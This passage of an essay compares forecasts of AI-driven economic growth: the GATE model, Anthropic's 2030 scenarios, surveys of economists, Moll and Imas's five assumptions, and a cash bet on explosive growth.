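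Potlogea and Ho take the difference as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they accept that investors may see obstacles that GATE leaves out. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because investors have to consider regulation, competition and the cost of robots, none of which are in GATE. The model also omits AI's possible harms, so the investment that is optimal in the model may not be best for society. The real economy could not follow the default path without spending on something like this scale.

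Several other omissions make GATE's growth rates too high. In the model, businesses start using AI for a task as soon as it becomes capable of it, although slow adoption was the economists' most common reason for modest forecasts in the survey by Karger and colleagues. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post announcing the model, acknowledges that the model lets AI software replace people at every task, including physical work that would probably require robots. The model also omits training data shortages and companies with enough market power to restrict supply.

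Other omissions make GATE's growth too low. In the model, AI does not speed up research outside chips and algorithms, and total factor productivity never rises. The developers left this out partly because it could make growth accelerate without limit, which their method could not easily handle. Some AI researchers also argue that AI could improve its own software much faster than GATE allows, even without more chips or a larger economy.

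It is also unclear whether some of the simplifications raise or lower growth. For example, ρ stays constant, but the relationship between people and AI will probably change. AI that handles routine work can make an experienced lawyer more productive, while a more capable system might replace the lawyer. The list of tasks is also fixed, so people never move into new kinds of work. New tasks that only people can do would create new bottlenecks, but they could also give displaced workers valuable work.

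### Anthropic's scenarios

Korinek and colleagues also model the economy as a collection of complementary tasks, but they cover only the United States up to 2030 and let AI do only cognitive work. The bottlenecks in their model are somewhat stronger than GATE's, equivalent to a ρ of −1. They calculate AI's share of the economy's work by multiplying the share of tasks AI can affect by how often people use it for those tasks.

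| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| AI's share of all work | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Only the extreme scenario reaches double-digit growth. In that scenario AI does 30% of the work, the same share at which growth in GATE can exceed 20%. Growth is lower than in GATE partly because AI only somewhat more than doubles productivity where people use it, whereas GATE can add many digital workers to each automated task.

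Growth is still very fast because AI use expands so quickly. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI could affect 14% of tasks in mid-2026 and that people used it for about a tenth of that work, or 1.4% of the total. In the extreme scenario, that share rises to 30% in three and a half years. AI adds 32% to GDP by 2030 in this scenario, but the gain is 21% if capital is slow to expand and 43% if capital is available without limit at the usual return.

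Faster research contributes little in any of the scenarios. Even in the extreme one, AI raises the stock of ideas by 0.6% by 2030, because research budgets grow only in line with GDP and new ideas take decades to accumulate. The researchers say this estimate is probably too low, since their model omits some ways research and automation could speed each other up.

The team also surveyed 10,980 US adults about what AI will be able to do by 2030, how much people will use it and how much time it will save. They put each complete set of answers into the model. The median result was GDP growth of 5.3% in 2030, with the middle half of results between 3% and 10%. The public's direct forecast in the survey by Karger and colleagues was only 2.4% a year for 2025–2029. The two surveys cover different people and periods, but the comparison suggests that people can expect rapid progress in AI and still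 forecast less growth than a model would calculate from those expectations.

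## Why the surveys and the models disagree

In GATE's default simulation, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist forecast US growth of 2.5% a year for 2025–2029. The economists were predicting average growth in one rich country over five years, while GATE simulates a single year on the best path that an all-knowing planner could choose, in a world where AI can eventually do every task.

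About one percentage point of the gap arises because the survey covers US growth, while the models cover world growth. Fortune (2026) puts world growth at 3.5%, compared with a recent US average of 2.4%. Economists' doubts about rapid AI progress explain another 0.8 points, since their median forecast rises by that much, to 3.3%, in the rapid scenario. The survey's early end date could explain much more.

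Timing is a weaker explanation for the forecasts about later decades. Economists in the LEAP survey gave a median forecast of 4.0% annual growth for the rapid scenario. Five years of 20% growth and fifteen years of 2.5% growth would average 6.6% a year. If McCluskey's recollection that the survey figure covers all of 2030–2050 is right, at least half of the economists do not expect even five years of growth like GATE's in that scenario.

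### AI progress or economic effects

Cunningham, who compiled the list of fourteen forecasts, concluded, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." In this view, people differ mainly over how capable AI will become, and much less over how quickly businesses will adopt it or how well its output can replace human services. Acemoglu's 0.07 points and the models of explosive growth would then be compatible, because they assume very different AI capabilities.

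Weighting the economists' scenario forecasts by their probabilities, which reproduces their unconditional median, offers a simple test:

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% ≈ 2.5%

The match is only approximate, because medians do not have to average out exactly. The same sum shows what would happen if economists changed their minds about AI, about its effects, or about both:

| Probability of the rapid scenario | If it brings 3.3% growth | If it brings 20% growth |
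|---|---|---|
| 14% | 2.5% | 4.8% |
| 100% | 3.3% | 20% |

Economists would raise their growth forecast more if they believed rapid AI progress would bring 20% growth than if they were certain rapid progress would happen. They would have to believe both to forecast growth like GATE's.

Karger and colleagues examined the question more formally by breaking down the variance of the forecasts, a measure of their spread. They had fitted bell curves to each economist's percentiles for the unconditional forecast and the rapid scenario. For each economist, they used these curves and the scenario probabilities to calculate a single curve for the slow and moderate scenarios combined. They then pooled all the economists' curves and divided the total variance into four parts.

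| Source of variance in economists' GDP forecasts | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance in economists' growth forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Almost all of the disagreement between economists is about AI's economic effects. For 2025–2029, disagreement about growth within a given scenario produces a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points, compared with less than 0.1 points for disagreement about AI progress.

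However, the 0.3% is small partly because economists expect similar growth in every scenario. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of at least 20%, and another quarter gave it 6.7% or less. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, the difference between those probabilities changes a forecast by only 0.13 points. If rapid progress meant 20% growth, the same difference would change the forecast by more than 2 points. The decomposition therefore measures disagreement among economists and cannot explain why they differ from people who expect explosive growth, few of whom took the survey. The better evidence against Cunningham is that economists forecast only 3.3% growth even when told to assume rapid progress.

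The decomposition would also count differences in how people pictured a scenario as disagreement about economics. Each scenario combines research, software, creative work and robotics, so two people who assumed the rapid scenario may have pictured AI with different abilities, or one may have pictured AI that barely meets the description and the other AI that far exceeds it. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower in robotics. The researchers also excluded the answers of 11% to 21% of economists, depending on the question, because those answers implied a negative variance, which is impossible.

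### AI capabilities in late 2026

AI has advanced since the survey closed. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new and workable solutions to hard research problems. The economists Moll and Imas (2026) write in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that AI capabilities are already exploding, and link to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids.

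Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, said in September 2026 that the range of tasks models can complete on their own doubles every four to seven months (Zhao 2026, *Anthropic's Chief Economist Looks Ahead to the "AI Future"*). If the length of those tasks doubles at the same rate, AI would take 9 to 16 months to progress from the 8-hour software jobs in the slow scenario to the five-day jobs in the moderate one.

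This evidence makes the slow scenario less likely, at least for cognitive work, but it has little bearing on robots. It also does little to close the gap between economists' forecasts and explosive-growth models. Based on the median figures, even an economist who switched from certainty of slow progress to certainty of rapid progress would raise their growth forecast by only 1.3 percentage points.

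### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

Moll and Imas describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI but consider growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, though they stress that it is very uncertain and not a forecast. That baseline is well above the surveyed economists' median forecasts but far below GATE's results.

One recommendation is to ask how much richer people will be in 15 years before choosing a growth rate. An economy that doubles in that time grows by 4.7% a year. An economy growing by 16.6% a year would be ten times larger after 15 years and a hundred times larger after 30.

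Moll and Imas accept that a standard textbook model can produce explosive growth once machines replace labour. They argue that double-digit growth in practice requires five assumptions, all of which must hold:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
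5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The claim that all five assumptions must hold is too strong. GATE still produces growth above 20% without the fifth, even though total factor productivity never rises in the model. Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument also needs no technical progress. The assumptions are linked, because fast automation would raise profits and so encourage investment. If each had a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold would therefore be higher than the 17% implied by independence. The fourth assumption probably matters least for long-run growth, because a single destructive attack lowers the level of output, and attacks would have to keep getting worse to hold down its growth rate.

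### Speed and breadth of automation

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) sets out the bottleneck argument for slow growth, which is that the economy comes to depend on whatever is essential but hard to improve.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that machines in the United States have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at individual tasks. A firm automates a task once a machine can do it as cheaply as a worker, so the firm gains only afterward, as the machine keeps improving. They estimate that total factor productivity would have grown 87% less between 1950 and 2023 if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950.

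In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth accelerates but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy automates like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. In both cases, tasks still done by people hold back growth.

These results show that bottlenecks can delay an explosion by decades without preventing it. However, the past may be a poor guide to AI that can learn most jobs, and the measurements are rough. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research to find out which tasks businesses had automated and when, a step they call "heroic".

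GATE contains bottlenecks too, but automation spreads so quickly in the simulation that Potlogea and Ho still found growth above 20%. Optimists can also appeal to history. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in Asterisk, Besiroglu argued that growth accelerated greatly after the invention of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution, and that poorer countries catching up with richer ones have often grown at double-digit rates. Catch-up growth shows that an economy can build factories and retrain workers very quickly. But those countries could copy technology that already worked elsewhere, and the country furthest ahead cannot.

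For now, evidence on adoption supports the economists' lower forecasts. The Clark Center's *AI and Growth* (2025) reports that most companies were still experimenting with AI or running pilots, and only about a third had begun to use it at scale. In the discussion that Zhao reported, McCrory said one reason is that large companies keep their data in separate systems, and AI may not help much until they reorganise it, which is expensive. These costs fall mainly in the first years, so they are better evidence about growth in 2030 than in 2045.

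### Demand for what people still do

When machines make some goods very cheap, people can spend more of their income on everything else. This shift affects GDP growth, which is roughly the average growth of all goods and services, weighted by spending on each. Suppose half of spending goes to services that people provide, and the output of those services grows by 2% a year. For GDP to grow by 15%, the automated half must grow by 28%. If the share spent on services people provide rises to 80%, the automated part must grow by 67%.

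Imas expects such a shift. *What will be scarce?* describes a growing "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human provided them. Imas compares the shift with the move of 40% of American workers from farms to factories and offices.

The comparison supports Moll and Imas in one respect, since machines transformed farming without causing explosive growth in the whole economy. However, many former farm workers moved into industries that machines could later improve. Human contact is different, because a machine cannot replace the person without removing what the customer is paying for. How much this slows growth depends on how much people will want human service when an AI alternative costs almost nothing. GATE does not include a preference for human service, and there is little evidence yet on how strong that preference will be.

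### Investment and customers

Actual AI investment is far below what GATE's planner chooses, but it is growing fast. The largest cloud companies plan to spend $500 billion more than they did in 2026, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). That increase equals about 1.6% of US GDP. Kotlikoff's *Torsten Slok Is Cautiously Bullish On AI* (2026) reports that AI is on track to account for more than half of US net domestic investment by 2028 and two-thirds by 2030.

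AI-related investment contributed 1.39 percentage points to US growth over the four quarters to September 2026, according to a Business Today report cited by EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). This is good evidence that firms will invest heavily when they expect AI to pay off, but weak evidence that AI makes the economy more productive, because building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it. Investment also adds to growth only while it is rising, so its contribution would fall to zero if it stayed at its current level.

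A fall in AI spending would reduce GDP growth. In the survey of macroeconomists that Econbrowser describes, respondents named a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause of the next recession, although their most common answer for when that recession would happen was 2029 or later.

Weak consumer demand could also limit growth. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45% by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Workers might then spend less, but the model leaves out this effect, so its 15% growth may be too high. Supporters of explosive growth can answer that households do not have to buy all the output, and in GATE, much of it goes into more chips and machines. But investors will keep funding these only if they expect demand for what the machines eventually produce.

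### Automated research

Growth theorists disagree about how soon AI research could raise growth. Korinek and colleagues find almost no effect on growth by 2030, partly because research still depends on physical tasks such as running experiments. Their model assumes that a one-time increase in research effort raises the stock of ideas but does not permanently speed up its growth.

Jones and Tonetti include more of the feedback between research and automation. In their model, new ideas improve machines, and better machines automate more tasks, including some in research. This cycle speeds up growth for at least 50 years even if AI continues the historical pattern, but the remaining human tasks keep the acceleration slow.

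The Navier–Stokes result suggests that AI can now do some of the hardest theoretical research. But a new drug or battery also needs laboratory work, trials and factories, and progress in mathematics is weak evidence of how quickly AI can speed those up. Automated research therefore strengthens the case for explosive growth in the long run more than it does for the next few years.

### Measured growth and what GDP misses

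AI has barely affected measured productivity so far. Fortune reported that Bank of America put the effect at 0.1% in May 2026 but expects the eventual boost to be ten times larger. In late November, Wolfers (2026), in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt*, was still waiting for a productivity boom.

These figures are evidence against GATE's default timeline, in which growth surges within five years of 2025, but they do not rule out a later boom. Even in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, almost all of AI's effect on output comes after 2027. The researchers note that the small labour market effects so far could mean either that AI will matter little or that a much larger change has just begun.

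GDP may also miss some of AI's benefits, as Moll and Imas expect. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* explains how GDP growth could stay low even if machines did all the work. Suppose the output of today's goods grows by 30% a year, but people come to spend 90% of their money on new products whose output grows by only 2%. GDP growth would then be 4.8%, the average of the two rates weighted by spending. This average includes the growth in output of the new products, but not how much better off people became when those products first appeared.

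The essay does not present this as a very strong reason to expect slow growth under full automation. But because of it, someone could forecast 4% growth and still expect AI to transform daily life.

### Starting beliefs

More debate may not narrow the disagreement. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5% and the median AI expert 25%. Participants then read one another's arguments and could win rewards for predicting the other group's answers. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5% and the experts' was still 25%.

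In a follow-up, 22 people with opposing views each spent between 20 and 80 hours learning to summarise the other side's arguments to that side's satisfaction. Their forecasts did not converge either. The essay's author, a sceptic of explosive growth, concludes that the arguments on both sides are too weak to change beliefs formed over a lifetime. Jones and Tonetti's model illustrates the problem, since it produces either ordinary or explosive growth depending on its assumptions. This explanation also fits the survey, where economists often relied on the history of earlier technologies to forecast the effects of unprecedented AI.

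### Moll's bet

Moll has also bet $40,000 against the philosopher William MacAskill's $10,000 that growth will not be explosive. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), agreed in August, MacAskill wins if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. On the same terms, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 on fast growth against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. At these four-to-one odds, the bets are fair if the chance of such growth is 20%.

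The bettors compare each quarter with the highest level of GDP per person reached at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession does not count. They use official US data, and only humans count as people. If no quarter qualifies, Moll and Ho win when the figures for the end of 2033 appear in early 2034. (In November, EconoTimes described stakes of $20,000 against $80,000 and named the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the economist Robin Hanson as participants, none of which is in the August terms.)

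The bet covers the early 2030s, which the main survey leaves out, and a single year of very fast growth is enough for Moll to lose. But the threshold is so high that Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, with GDP growth of 15.4% in 2030, would only just reach it once population growth is subtracted. If the economy grew by 12% a year from 2030 to 2033, Moll would win the bet even though growth would be far above the 4% to 5% that Moll and Imas consider reasonable.
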